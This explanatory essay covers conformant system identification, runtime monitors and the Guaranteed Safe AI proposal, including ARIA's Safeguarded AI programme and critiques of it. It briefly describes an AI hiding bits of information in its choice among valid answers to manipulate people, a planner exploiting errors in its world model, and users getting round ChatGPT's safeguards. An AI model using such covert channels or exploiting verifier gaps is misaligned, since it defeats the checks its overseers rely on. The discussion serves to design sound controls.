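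$$\mathcal Y_k^{(m)}(T) \subseteq \mathcal Y_k^{(m)}(M) \quad \text{for all } m \text{ and } k .$$

If the model can produce every output that the real system can, a proof that the model never produces a bad output carries over to the real system, as with an over-approximation. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is also necessary for every such proof to carry over. If the real system could produce an output that the model cannot, the claim that this output never occurs would be true of the model but false of the real system.

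Reachset conformance is weaker than over-approximation because it compares the system with the model at each moment separately. Suppose a gauge reads the level of a tank twice, and in the model the level is either 3 both times or 5 both times. If the real level rises from 3 to 5, each reading is still in the model's set {3, 5}, although the model has no such run. A proof that the model's level never exceeds 5 therefore also holds for the real tank, but a proof that the level never rises does not. Claims about how the level changes between readings require trace conformance, which means that the model contains every complete run of the real system.

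In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) fitted both kinds of model to a simulated pendulum. In 99% of new runs, every reading lay within the sets that the reachset-conformant models predicted, but these models could not reproduce any run from start to finish. The trace-conformant models reproduced 98% of the runs with sets of nearly the same size.

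Nobody can compute the left side of the condition for a real system, so engineers replace it with measurements and check that every measured output $y_k^{(m)}$ lies in $\mathcal Y_k^{(m)}(M)$. This check shows only that the model covers the behaviour they measured.

### Fitting a disturbance set

Conformant identification builds such a model from data:

1. Engineers choose a simple model that predicts a single outcome.
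2. They add disturbances, unknown quantities that may take any value in a set $\mathcal W$ at every step.
3. A program looks for the smallest $\mathcal W$ with which the model's predictions contain all the measurements.

The third step is an optimization problem:

$$\min_{\mathcal W} \ \sum_{m,k} \text{size}\big(\mathcal Y_k^{(m)}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_k^{(m)} \in \mathcal Y_k^{(m)} \ \text{for all } m \text{ and } k .$$

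Without the minimization, the program could return a set that is consistent with every measurement but too large to prove anything useful. If the model is linear and $\mathcal W$ is a box, the size being minimized and the constraints are both linear in the widths of the box, so standard software solves the problem quickly. For a nonlinear model, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff use a linear approximation and then enlarge the sets to account for the approximation error.

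Suppose a tank starts empty and holds 12.5 units of water, and each fill should add 1.0 unit. With $x_k$ for the level after $k$ fills, the model is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + 1.0 + w_k, \qquad w_k \in \mathcal W .$$

In the tests, fills add between 0.9 and 1.2 units, so the smallest disturbance set is $\mathcal W = [-0.1,\ 0.2]$. The model then predicts a level between $0.9k$ and $1.2k$ after $k$ fills. Ten fills add at most 12.0 units, which proves that they do not overflow the tank.

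Then one test takes place with a partly blocked drain. Less water escapes during the fill, and the level rises by 1.4 units. The disturbance set grows to $[-0.1,\ 0.4]$, the bound for ten fills becomes 14.0, and the proof fails. Under the new model, we can still prove that eight fills are safe, because they add at most 11.2 units.

The model has no variable for the drain, but it now covers a partly blocked drain because the disturbance can take the values that the blockage causes. The disturbance set can account for an omitted variable in this way only if the tests varied it. Without the last test, the engineers would have kept the bound of 12.0, and ten fills with a partly blocked drain could have overflowed the tank.

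Sometimes no disturbance set can account for the data. For example, if rain raises the level while nobody is filling the tank, this model cannot reproduce the measurement, because it allows the level to change only during a fill. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff treat such a failure as a sign that the model needs further disturbances or different equations.

If sensors measure every variable, the disturbance at each step can also be calculated as the difference between the measured next state and the predicted one. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses these differences for three benchmark problems, including a pole balanced on a cart and a quadrotor, and attributes the entire mismatch between model and system to the disturbance set $\mathcal W$. The resulting set may not be the smallest, because it must also cover predictions over several steps.

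### A robot arm that became unstable

In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) fitted disturbance sets to a real robot arm with six joints. They recorded 33 minutes and 20 seconds of movements to random targets, measuring every 4 milliseconds. They treated each measurement as the start of a new test, which gave them 497,880 tests per joint.

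They fitted models of different detail to the same data. The simplest describes only the motion of a joint. Others add the observer, a program that estimates the joint's speed from its position, or the delay in transmitting commands and measurements. The numbers below are for the first joint:

| Model | Size of the predicted sets | Acceleration disturbance (rad/s²) | Controllers designed with this kind of model |
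|---|---|---|---|
| motion only | 0.0322 | 2.20 | real arm became unstable |
| motion and observer | 0.0032 | 1.73 | real arm became unstable |
| motion and delay | 0.0025 | 1.78 | worked, after a second round for two joints |
| motion, observer and delay | 0.0022 | 0.76 | worked in the first round |

All four models cover the original measurements but led to very different controllers. A controller's gain determines how strongly it corrects a position error. For the first joint, the simplest model led to a gain of about 9,700 and the most detailed one to about 370, close to the 400 that Liu and colleagues had first set by hand. The real arm became unstable with the high gains. The models that include the delay had predicted this instability, because their sets grow very large at high gains.

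Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that reachset conformance does not transfer stability from a model to the real system, and to the original tests not having excited the relevant behaviour. After they added the new measurements, the disturbance sets of the simplest models became so large that no controller met the requirements.

Their remedy is to fit the model, design the controller, run the arm, add the new measurements to the data, and repeat until every new measurement lies within the predicted sets. The procedure resembles CEGAR with the physical arm in place of the concrete model. But a failed round can damage the arm or endanger the operator, whereas a spurious counterexample in CEGAR only uses computing time.

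### One model for a brake in many conditions

Lützow and colleagues applied conformant identification to a car brake on a test bench. Their model predicts the brake's pressure and torque. Friction is a major source of uncertainty because it varies with temperature, wear, water and rust. In each of eight tests, the brake slowed a disk from the equivalent of 100 km/h. The test conditions included a wet surface and a corroded one. Fitting a separate conventional model to every combination of conditions would have taken 96 models.

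A single disturbance set fitted to six of the tests also covered the two tests held back from the fitting. The program gave three of the six possible disturbances a size of zero.

Lützow and colleagues then doubled a gain in the pressure controller's software, leaving the brake itself unchanged, and ran a ninth test. The pressure rose faster, and the old model did not fully cover it between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the test. Refitting the model enlarged the disturbance in the pressure equation from 1.30 to 1.71 and in the torque from 0.27 to 0.73. When engineers have to assess such a change before they can test it, Lützow and colleagues suggest enlarging the set by a margin based on experience, which gives no statistical guarantee.

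Engineers can also combine models of separate components. If one model's set contains the real pressure, and a second model computes the torque for every pressure in that set, the result contains the real torque. Lützow and colleagues prove that connecting conformant models in series, in parallel or in feedback loops produces a conformant model. For the brake, they connected a friction model to a neural network fitted to the hydraulic unit's inputs and outputs. The combined model covered the measured torques, but its sets were wider than those of the model they had fitted as a whole.

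### What a finite number of tests guarantees

A fitted set contains all the runs used to fit it, but a new run may fall outside. Suppose the new run and the $n$ test runs come from the same conditions, so that any of the $n+1$ runs could equally well have been the new one. Imagine fitting the set to all of them. If the program fits $d$ numbers, at most $d$ runs determine the result, and removing any other run would leave it unchanged. The new run can lie outside the set fitted to the other $n$ only if it is one of those $d$ runs. Therefore

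$$\Pr(\text{new run outside the set}) \ \le\ \frac{d}{n+1} .$$

For the tank, $d = 2$, because the smallest and largest fills determine the set. After 99 test fills, the probability that the next fill lies outside the range is at most 2%. For a sequence of ten fills, the bound is ten times as high, so bringing it back down to 2% takes about ten times as many tests.

With the six numbers and six tests for the brake, the formula guarantees an average coverage of only 1/7, or about 14%. The set also contained the two remaining tests, which is encouraging, but Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests and more varied brake commands.

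Larger data sets give better guarantees. For the pendulum model, which has five fitted numbers, 500 runs are enough to guarantee at least 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%, and about 1,160 runs are enough to guarantee 98% at the same confidence. On measured data from an industrial robot, models that Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff fitted to 200 short runs covered about 98% of new runs. A safety proof based on such a model guarantees nothing for up to 2% of runs.

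These percentages hold only if the tests are independent samples of the conditions in which people later use the system. The half million tests of the robot arm overlap, so they count as far fewer independent tests. A thousand fills in summer guarantee nothing about autumn, when leaves fall into the drain. Engineers can block the drain on purpose, but the percentage then applies to the mixture of conditions in the tests, not to normal use. For systems that interact with people or operate in open environments, researchers disagree on whether anyone can establish that a model covers the system's behaviour.

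### Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can also check the model while the system is running. Zou argues that an autonomous vehicle must keep checking whether it is still in the conditions its developers validated it for, such as good visibility.

In the Simplex design, a common arrangement dating from the 1990s, a complex, unverified controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simpler backup when a check fails. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex adds monitors that check the physical behaviour as well as the controller's decisions. It generates these monitors automatically from the verified model, along with a proof that they are correct.

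Mitsch and Platzer also use a water tank as their example. Let $x$ be the level, $m$ the highest permitted level and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between two decisions. The controller may choose any net inflow $f$ with

$$-1 \ \le\ f \ \le\ \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon} .$$

Before the next decision, the level rises by at most $f\varepsilon \le m - x$, so it never exceeds $m$. At each step, the monitor checks whether the chosen flow satisfies $f\varepsilon \le m - x$. It also checks whether the model could have produced the new reading, so the new level must equal $x + ft$ for some time $t \le \varepsilon$. The safety proof covers all paths of the model, while the monitor looks for one path that matches the measurements.

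As long as every step passes the monitor's check, the measured run matches a path of the verified model, so the proof applies to that run. Nobody has to show in advance that the model covers all future runs. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built *VeriPhy*, which turns verified models into executable controllers with such monitors, and tried these controllers on robot hardware.

### Detecting a deviation in time

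A monitor helps only if it detects a deviation while a safe recovery is still possible. In the tank model with the narrow disturbance set, a fill adds between 0.9 and 1.2 units. Suppose the backup controller stops all filling after the first fill outside this range. A tenth fill then starts from a level of at most 10.8. If it adds 1.4 units, the level reaches at most 12.2, and the tank does not overflow. Ten fills are therefore safe with the monitor, whereas the wider disturbance set justified only eight.

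This argument assumes that no single fill adds more than 1.7 units. If a fill can add 2.0, the level can jump from 10.8 to 12.8, and the monitor detects the deviation only after the overflow. More generally, Mitsch and Platzer state that guaranteeing safe recovery requires a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Without such a limit, the monitor can still start the backup at the first deviation it detects, but only as a best effort. The monitor also compares readings only when the sensors take them, so it can miss what happens in between.

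The backup has to work under the conditions that triggered it. If the drain is partly blocked, stopping the supply is enough. If the unexpected water is rain, the level keeps rising after the supply stops, so the backup needs an outlet that removes water faster than the rain adds it.

Inaccurate sensors make detection harder. If the gauge can be wrong by 0.1 units in either direction, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.2. The monitor then has to accept a measured rise of 1.4 because the real rise may have been 1.2, so it can miss the partly blocked drain. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems in which sensors do not reveal the full state.

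For the original three-level tank, a monitor that reads only the level would be useless. Suppose the engineers verified variant A, but the real tank is variant B. During the sequence fetch, fill, clog, fill, the clog does not change the level, so the first reading that contradicts the model is the overflow. A sensor in the drain would detect the clog one step earlier, when the operator can still leave the valve closed.

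## What guaranteed safe AI asks of its world model

The tank has only a few variables, and its engineers can add a sensor if they discover a missing variable. An AI system that runs a power grid or directs household robots affects much more of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes proving such systems safe too.

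Guaranteed safe AI combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. No output takes effect until the verifier has approved it, so people can use the AI without understanding how it works inside.

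Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone are not enough to show that a system is safe. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A million safe miles are also weak evidence that a self-driving car will stay safe if other drivers later start to behave more aggressively around it.

### Which effects the model must include

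For a state $s$ and an action $u$, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over the next state and the AI's next observation:

$$m(s,u) \subseteq \Delta(O \times S).$$

Here $O$ is the set of possible observations, $S$ is the set of states, and $\Delta$ is the set of all probability distributions over observation-state pairs. If the set always contains a single distribution, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. If it contains every distribution over certain outcomes, the model is nondeterministic about those outcomes, as with the clog in variant B. An interval abstraction, such as an overflow probability between 0.01 and 0.30, lies between these extremes. The specification assigns the AI's policy a value between 0 and 1 in a given world model, such as the probability of avoiding harm. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range.

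This formal definition does not require the model to match reality. An AI that fills variant B's tank would satisfy the definition even if its model described variant A. The paper's informal definition links the model to reality with the criterion that all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification should be included "and if feasible conservatively overapproximated".

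The model has to cover only what is "relevant", so it can leave out most of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues state that the model need not be complete, nor its predictions precise. An over-approximation allows both, as with the leaves and rust around the tank's drain. But judging a variable irrelevant is a claim about the world, and engineers who never thought of rain have made that claim without noticing.

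The words "if feasible" weaken the criterion, because a model can include an effect without over-approximating it. A verifier using the averaged model of the tank's level sensor could correctly prove that the probability of an overflow within ten fills stays below 25%, although the actual probability is 97% for the operator who fills the tank only in frost.

The paper also uses "safety" more broadly than verification researchers do, and some of its specifications compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an AI may raise the probability of an overflow by at most 0.22 compared with doing nothing. If the AI fills the tank, the probability is at most 0.30. If it does nothing, rain causes an overflow with a probability between 0.05 and 0.10. Subtracting one upper bound from the other gives 0.20, which is within the limit, but the real difference could be 0.25. The proof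 therefore needs a lower bound for doing nothing, and a model that only lists possible outcomes can't give one above zero.

### The paper's definition of a sound abstraction

A footnote in the paper defines when an abstract model is a sound abstraction of a concrete one. Let $f$ be one step of the concrete model and $g$ one step of the abstract model, and let $a$ send each concrete state to one or more abstract states. The condition is

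$$f \,;\, a \;\preceq\; a \,;\, g ,$$

where the semicolon means "followed by" and $\preceq$ means "is contained in". Taking a concrete step and then abstracting must give nothing that abstracting and then taking an abstract step could not also give. Without probabilities, if $F(s)$ and $\hat F(x)$ are the sets of possible successors in the two models, this becomes

$$\bigcup_{t \in F(s)} a(t) \;\subseteq\; \bigcup_{x \in a(s)} \hat F(x) \quad \text{for every concrete state } s.$$

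If each concrete state has only one abstract state, the condition requires exactly the transitions in the existential abstraction, so that abstraction is the smallest model that satisfies the condition. "Sound" therefore has its verification meaning here, rather than the one common in planning.

The tank model without the drain meets the condition if filling a high tank can either leave it high or make it overflow, but not if the modeller removed the effect that depends on the drain.

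When a concrete state can have several abstract states, the proof runs backwards, which is why the footnote also uses the name "reverse simulation". The proof starts with a concrete path to a bad state and any abstract state that represents the path's last state. The condition guarantees that this abstract state has a predecessor representing the second-to-last concrete state, and the same step repeats back to the start of the path. This assumes that every concrete state has at least one abstract state. If a modeller assigned none to an overflow, the left side of the condition would be empty for a step into an overflow, so the condition would still hold and the modeller could "prove" any tank safe.

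Probabilities make the condition stricter than it looks. In the footnote, $f$ and $g$ each give a single distribution per state. If each concrete state has one abstract state, both sides of the condition are single distributions, so one can contain the other only if they are equal. The model then could not omit whether the tank's level sensor is degraded, since that changes the probability of an overflow. It could omit this if $g$ may return a set of distributions, as the paper's formal world model does, and the set includes those for both a good and a degraded sensor.

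### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | What supports its claim to cover reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | nothing explicit |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | its training data |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models | tests of whether it takes human-made models seriously enough |
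| 3 | causal models, possibly machine-generated | a full audit by human experts |
| 4 | formally verified abstractions of physical laws | a proof that the abstraction is sound |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | no such claim is necessary |

Below Level 4, nothing proves that the model covers every real behaviour. A learned simulator may predict the tank's level accurately in every test and still assign zero probability to a clog that never occurred in its training data. Conformance tests could support a statistical claim about such a simulator, but Level 1 does not require them. The experts at Level 3 will notice that the model omits the drain only if one of them thinks of the drain.

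Level 5 avoids the problem but supports few claims, because without a world model a proof can only relate the AI's outputs to its inputs. For example, a proof could show that a controller never opens the valve when the gauge reads high, whatever the world is like, but not that the tank never overflows, because in some possible worlds rain fills the tank.

At Level 4, physics takes the place of the concrete model. Leaves, rust and dropped gloves all obey physical laws, so engineers don't have to remember each one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this would take an immense amount of computation, and suggest working in layers, as scientists do when they treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. This works for over-approximations because if each layer covers the one below it, the top layer covers the bottom one. The specification would also have to keep the system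 within conditions where current theories are accurate.

But the laws of physics do not determine whether there are leaves near this tank. A model that allows every initial state consistent with those laws includes states with a pile of leaves near the tank, or a truck about to hit it. The modellers have to exclude such states to obtain a proof, and only observation can justify excluding them.

### People as nondeterminism

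Many AI systems deal with people, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, some of which may be random, and requiring the verifier to check the specification for every combination of these behaviours. Such a model is easy to write down because it can allow people to do anything. Whether it leads to a useful proof depends on how their behaviour could lead to harm.

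Suppose anyone can add water to a tank that holds 12.5 units, but only through a pipe that lets in at most 1.4 units in any minute. An AI checks the level every minute and, if it is above 9, runs a pump that removes 1.5 units over the next minute. If the level is 9 or less at one check, it is at most 10.4 at the next. If it is above 9, the pump removes more than people can add, so the level at the checks never exceeds 10.4. Between checks, even if all the new water arrives before the pump has removed any, the level never exceeds 11.8, so the tank doesn't overflow. The proof covers everything people can do through the pipe, so it doesn't need a model of human psychology.

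Now suppose the AI has no pump and can only send messages to the operator. If the model allows the operator to react to any message in any way, every message could lead to an overflow, so the verifier rejects them all. A proof is possible only if the model excludes some reactions, and justifying those exclusions does require psychology.

### Allowing for errors in the model

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a discount for errors in the model. Suppose that, as long as the model has been right so far, it is wrong at the next step with probability at most $\varepsilon$. It is then right for all of the first $n$ steps with probability at least

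$$(1-\varepsilon)^n ,$$

so an AI that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with at least this probability. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 99% over ten steps, 90% over a hundred and 37% over a thousand. An AI that acts once a minute takes 10,080 steps in a week. To keep the guarantee at 99% for that long, $\varepsilon$ can be no more than about one in a million.

For this calculation, the model is wrong if it excludes the real outcome. A model in which each fill adds exactly 1.0 unit is almost always slightly wrong. A model that allows 0.9 to 1.2 units per fill is wrong much less often, and we can still use it to prove that ten fills do not overflow an empty 12.5-unit tank. A model that allows 0 to 2.0 units is wrong even less often, but with it we can prove only six fills safe. Widening the range therefore reduces $\varepsilon$ but weakens what we can prove.

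The paper also suggests letting the AI run only for a limited time and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but ten runs of a hundred steps carry the same total risk as one run of a thousand steps unless the engineers improve the model between runs.

The error rate may also depend on the AI. A planner that searches for the plan with the best predicted result tends to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them, so an $\varepsilon$ estimated during normal operation can be far too low. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

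### Accurate without being exact

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of the world outside a computer. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of rules, and that even if they did, it would be very hard to measure the initial conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees.

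Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to critics in early 2025 that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may predict only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Her reply addresses the worry about initial conditions well. If each fill adds at most 1.2 units, ten fills are safe from any starting level up to 0.5 units, so nobody needs to measure the level exactly. Her reply addresses the worry about missing rules less well, because a range for each fill, however wide, does not account for rain between fills.

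In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that developers who use a world model still have to convince everyone else that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time listing possible threats and examining each one.

A proof moves the problem to its assumptions, but it can also make the problem smaller. For the tank with the pump, the remaining assumptions concern the inflow, the pump, the gauge and the controller's timing, and engineers can test each of these without examining everything that people might do. A list of threats, like a world model, can omit whatever nobody thought of. An over-approximation helps here if it limits a total. A limit of 1.4 units a minute on all inflow covers hoses and rain as well as people, although somebody still has to establish that the limit holds.

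Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans very reliably, as it does in many of the scenarios that worry them most, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. However, a planner's model only has to contain one path that works, so an AI could become a very capable planner with a model that omits most of what can happen. A safety proof needs a model that contains every path that could do harm.

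Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded by Ammann's reply and dismissed the idea that useful over-approximations are feasible for these problems. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring the system while it runs would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor checks whether reality still fits the model. In the backup controller example, the monitor made ten fills safe instead of eight. Whether useful over-approximations are feasible depends on the domain, and the two sides have discussed several.

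### Screening viral proteins

Ammann's main example is a guarantee that a virus cannot infect humans. Predicting the course of an illness would require an impossibly detailed simulation of the body. Ammann proposes a simpler check:

1. List every protein that the virus's genes encode.
2. List every protein on the outer membrane of human cells.
3. For each pair, model a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres and determine whether the viral protein could help the virus enter the cell.
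4. If no pair allows entry, conclude that the virus cannot infect a human.

The method treats every possible entry into a cell as dangerous, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts these false alarms and would reduce them by developing antibodies against the suspect proteins, but acknowledges that the whole plan is beyond current capabilities.

This is an over-approximation if the lists cover every way into a cell. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that includes the membrane proteins but not their sugars could miss these viruses. Checking one pair at a time could also miss viruses that need several of their proteins to work together. These gaps resemble the missing drain, because more accurate simulations of the listed pairs would not reveal them. Biologists could add both routes to the model, but they would still need evidence that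 no others exist.

Hatfield-Dodds had raised a similar objection to an earlier proposal for DNA synthesis machines that would verify their products are safe for humans. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such verification would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A supporter of the proposal later explained that the machine would only check each sequence against a list of permitted ones. A program can easily prove that a machine obeys such a list. The experts who write the list would then have to decide which sequences are safe.

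### Psychology and suitable domains

Another critic asked Ammann how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The question matters because Ammann recommends guaranteed safe AI for systems that may be able to manipulate the people who talk to them.

Ammann proposes restricting the AI's outputs instead of modelling the people who receive them. If the verifier accepts only an answer that is provably correct and provably the only correct one, the AI can either give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit beyond the answer itself. This leaves little room for manipulation. But many practical problems have more than one acceptable answer. If 1,024 schedules for a power grid all meet the specification, an AI could hide ten bits in its choice among them. Ammann would limit this hidden information in such cases.

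This restriction excludes open-ended conversation, and Ammann agrees that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots. The approach is also poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann considers it best suited to domains that scientists understand well and in which small disturbances do not quickly grow large, such as power grid and supply chain management.

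In these domains, the law of large numbers can make the behaviour of many people predictable even if each individual's is not. Suppose each of a million households has a 1% chance of running a 2-kilowatt kettle at any moment. If they decide independently, total demand is about 20 megawatts and almost never exceeds 21. A model that allows people to do anything has to allow for 2,000 megawatts. But the lower figure assumes independence, and an AI that manages the grid could break that assumption by sending all households the same price signal. If a tenth of them switch on their kettles at once in response, demand is 200 megawatts. A proof that uses the lower figure therefore needs evidence that the AI's actions do not coordinate people in this way.

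### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The programme has since changed direction twice.

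In November 2025, ARIA cancelled plans to fund a team that would train specialised AI for this kind of work. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon be able to do the work anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software interacts with physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects, funded with £22 million, now test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware.

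Ammann, who has since become programme director, explains the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis published in May 2026. The original programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verifiers. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely than before and wants to make society more resilient instead. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is also developing open-source tools that let many AI agents build models and proofs together.

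The new focus favours systems whose program text or circuit design can serve as the concrete model. ARIA gives other reasons for the focus, citing the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity. It still hopes to extend the work to energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials, but for now the programme will produce less evidence about whether over-approximations of physical and social systems can be useful.

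One team continues to work on pharmaceutical supply chains. It has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA reports that the team is building and testing applications with industrial partners. Interviews are a good way to find out which variables matter, but they are less suited to establishing limits on failures that none of the professionals has experienced.

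### Cheaper proofs

Proofs about software, meanwhile, now take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

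The project is also an example of a proof with an explicit world model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the specification is that a program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The world model consists of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment, and the proofs cover 239 entry points for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. Readers can therefore see that the guarantee does not extend to larger inputs or other entry points.

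Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications, modelling the system and choosing the right abstractions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but Ammann expects the same shift and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions. AI can help by generating surprising paths that the model allows, which experts then compare with reality. This works well for finding behaviours that should not be in the model, but is less helpful for finding missing ones, because no path in the model contains them.

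Even models of computers omit such behaviours. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. The usual model of a processor excludes this attack because memory in the model changes only when something writes to it. A model that let any bit change at any time would include the attack, but then hardly any program would pass verification. A useful model has to limit which bits can change and how often, and engineers can justify that limit only by testing real memory chips.
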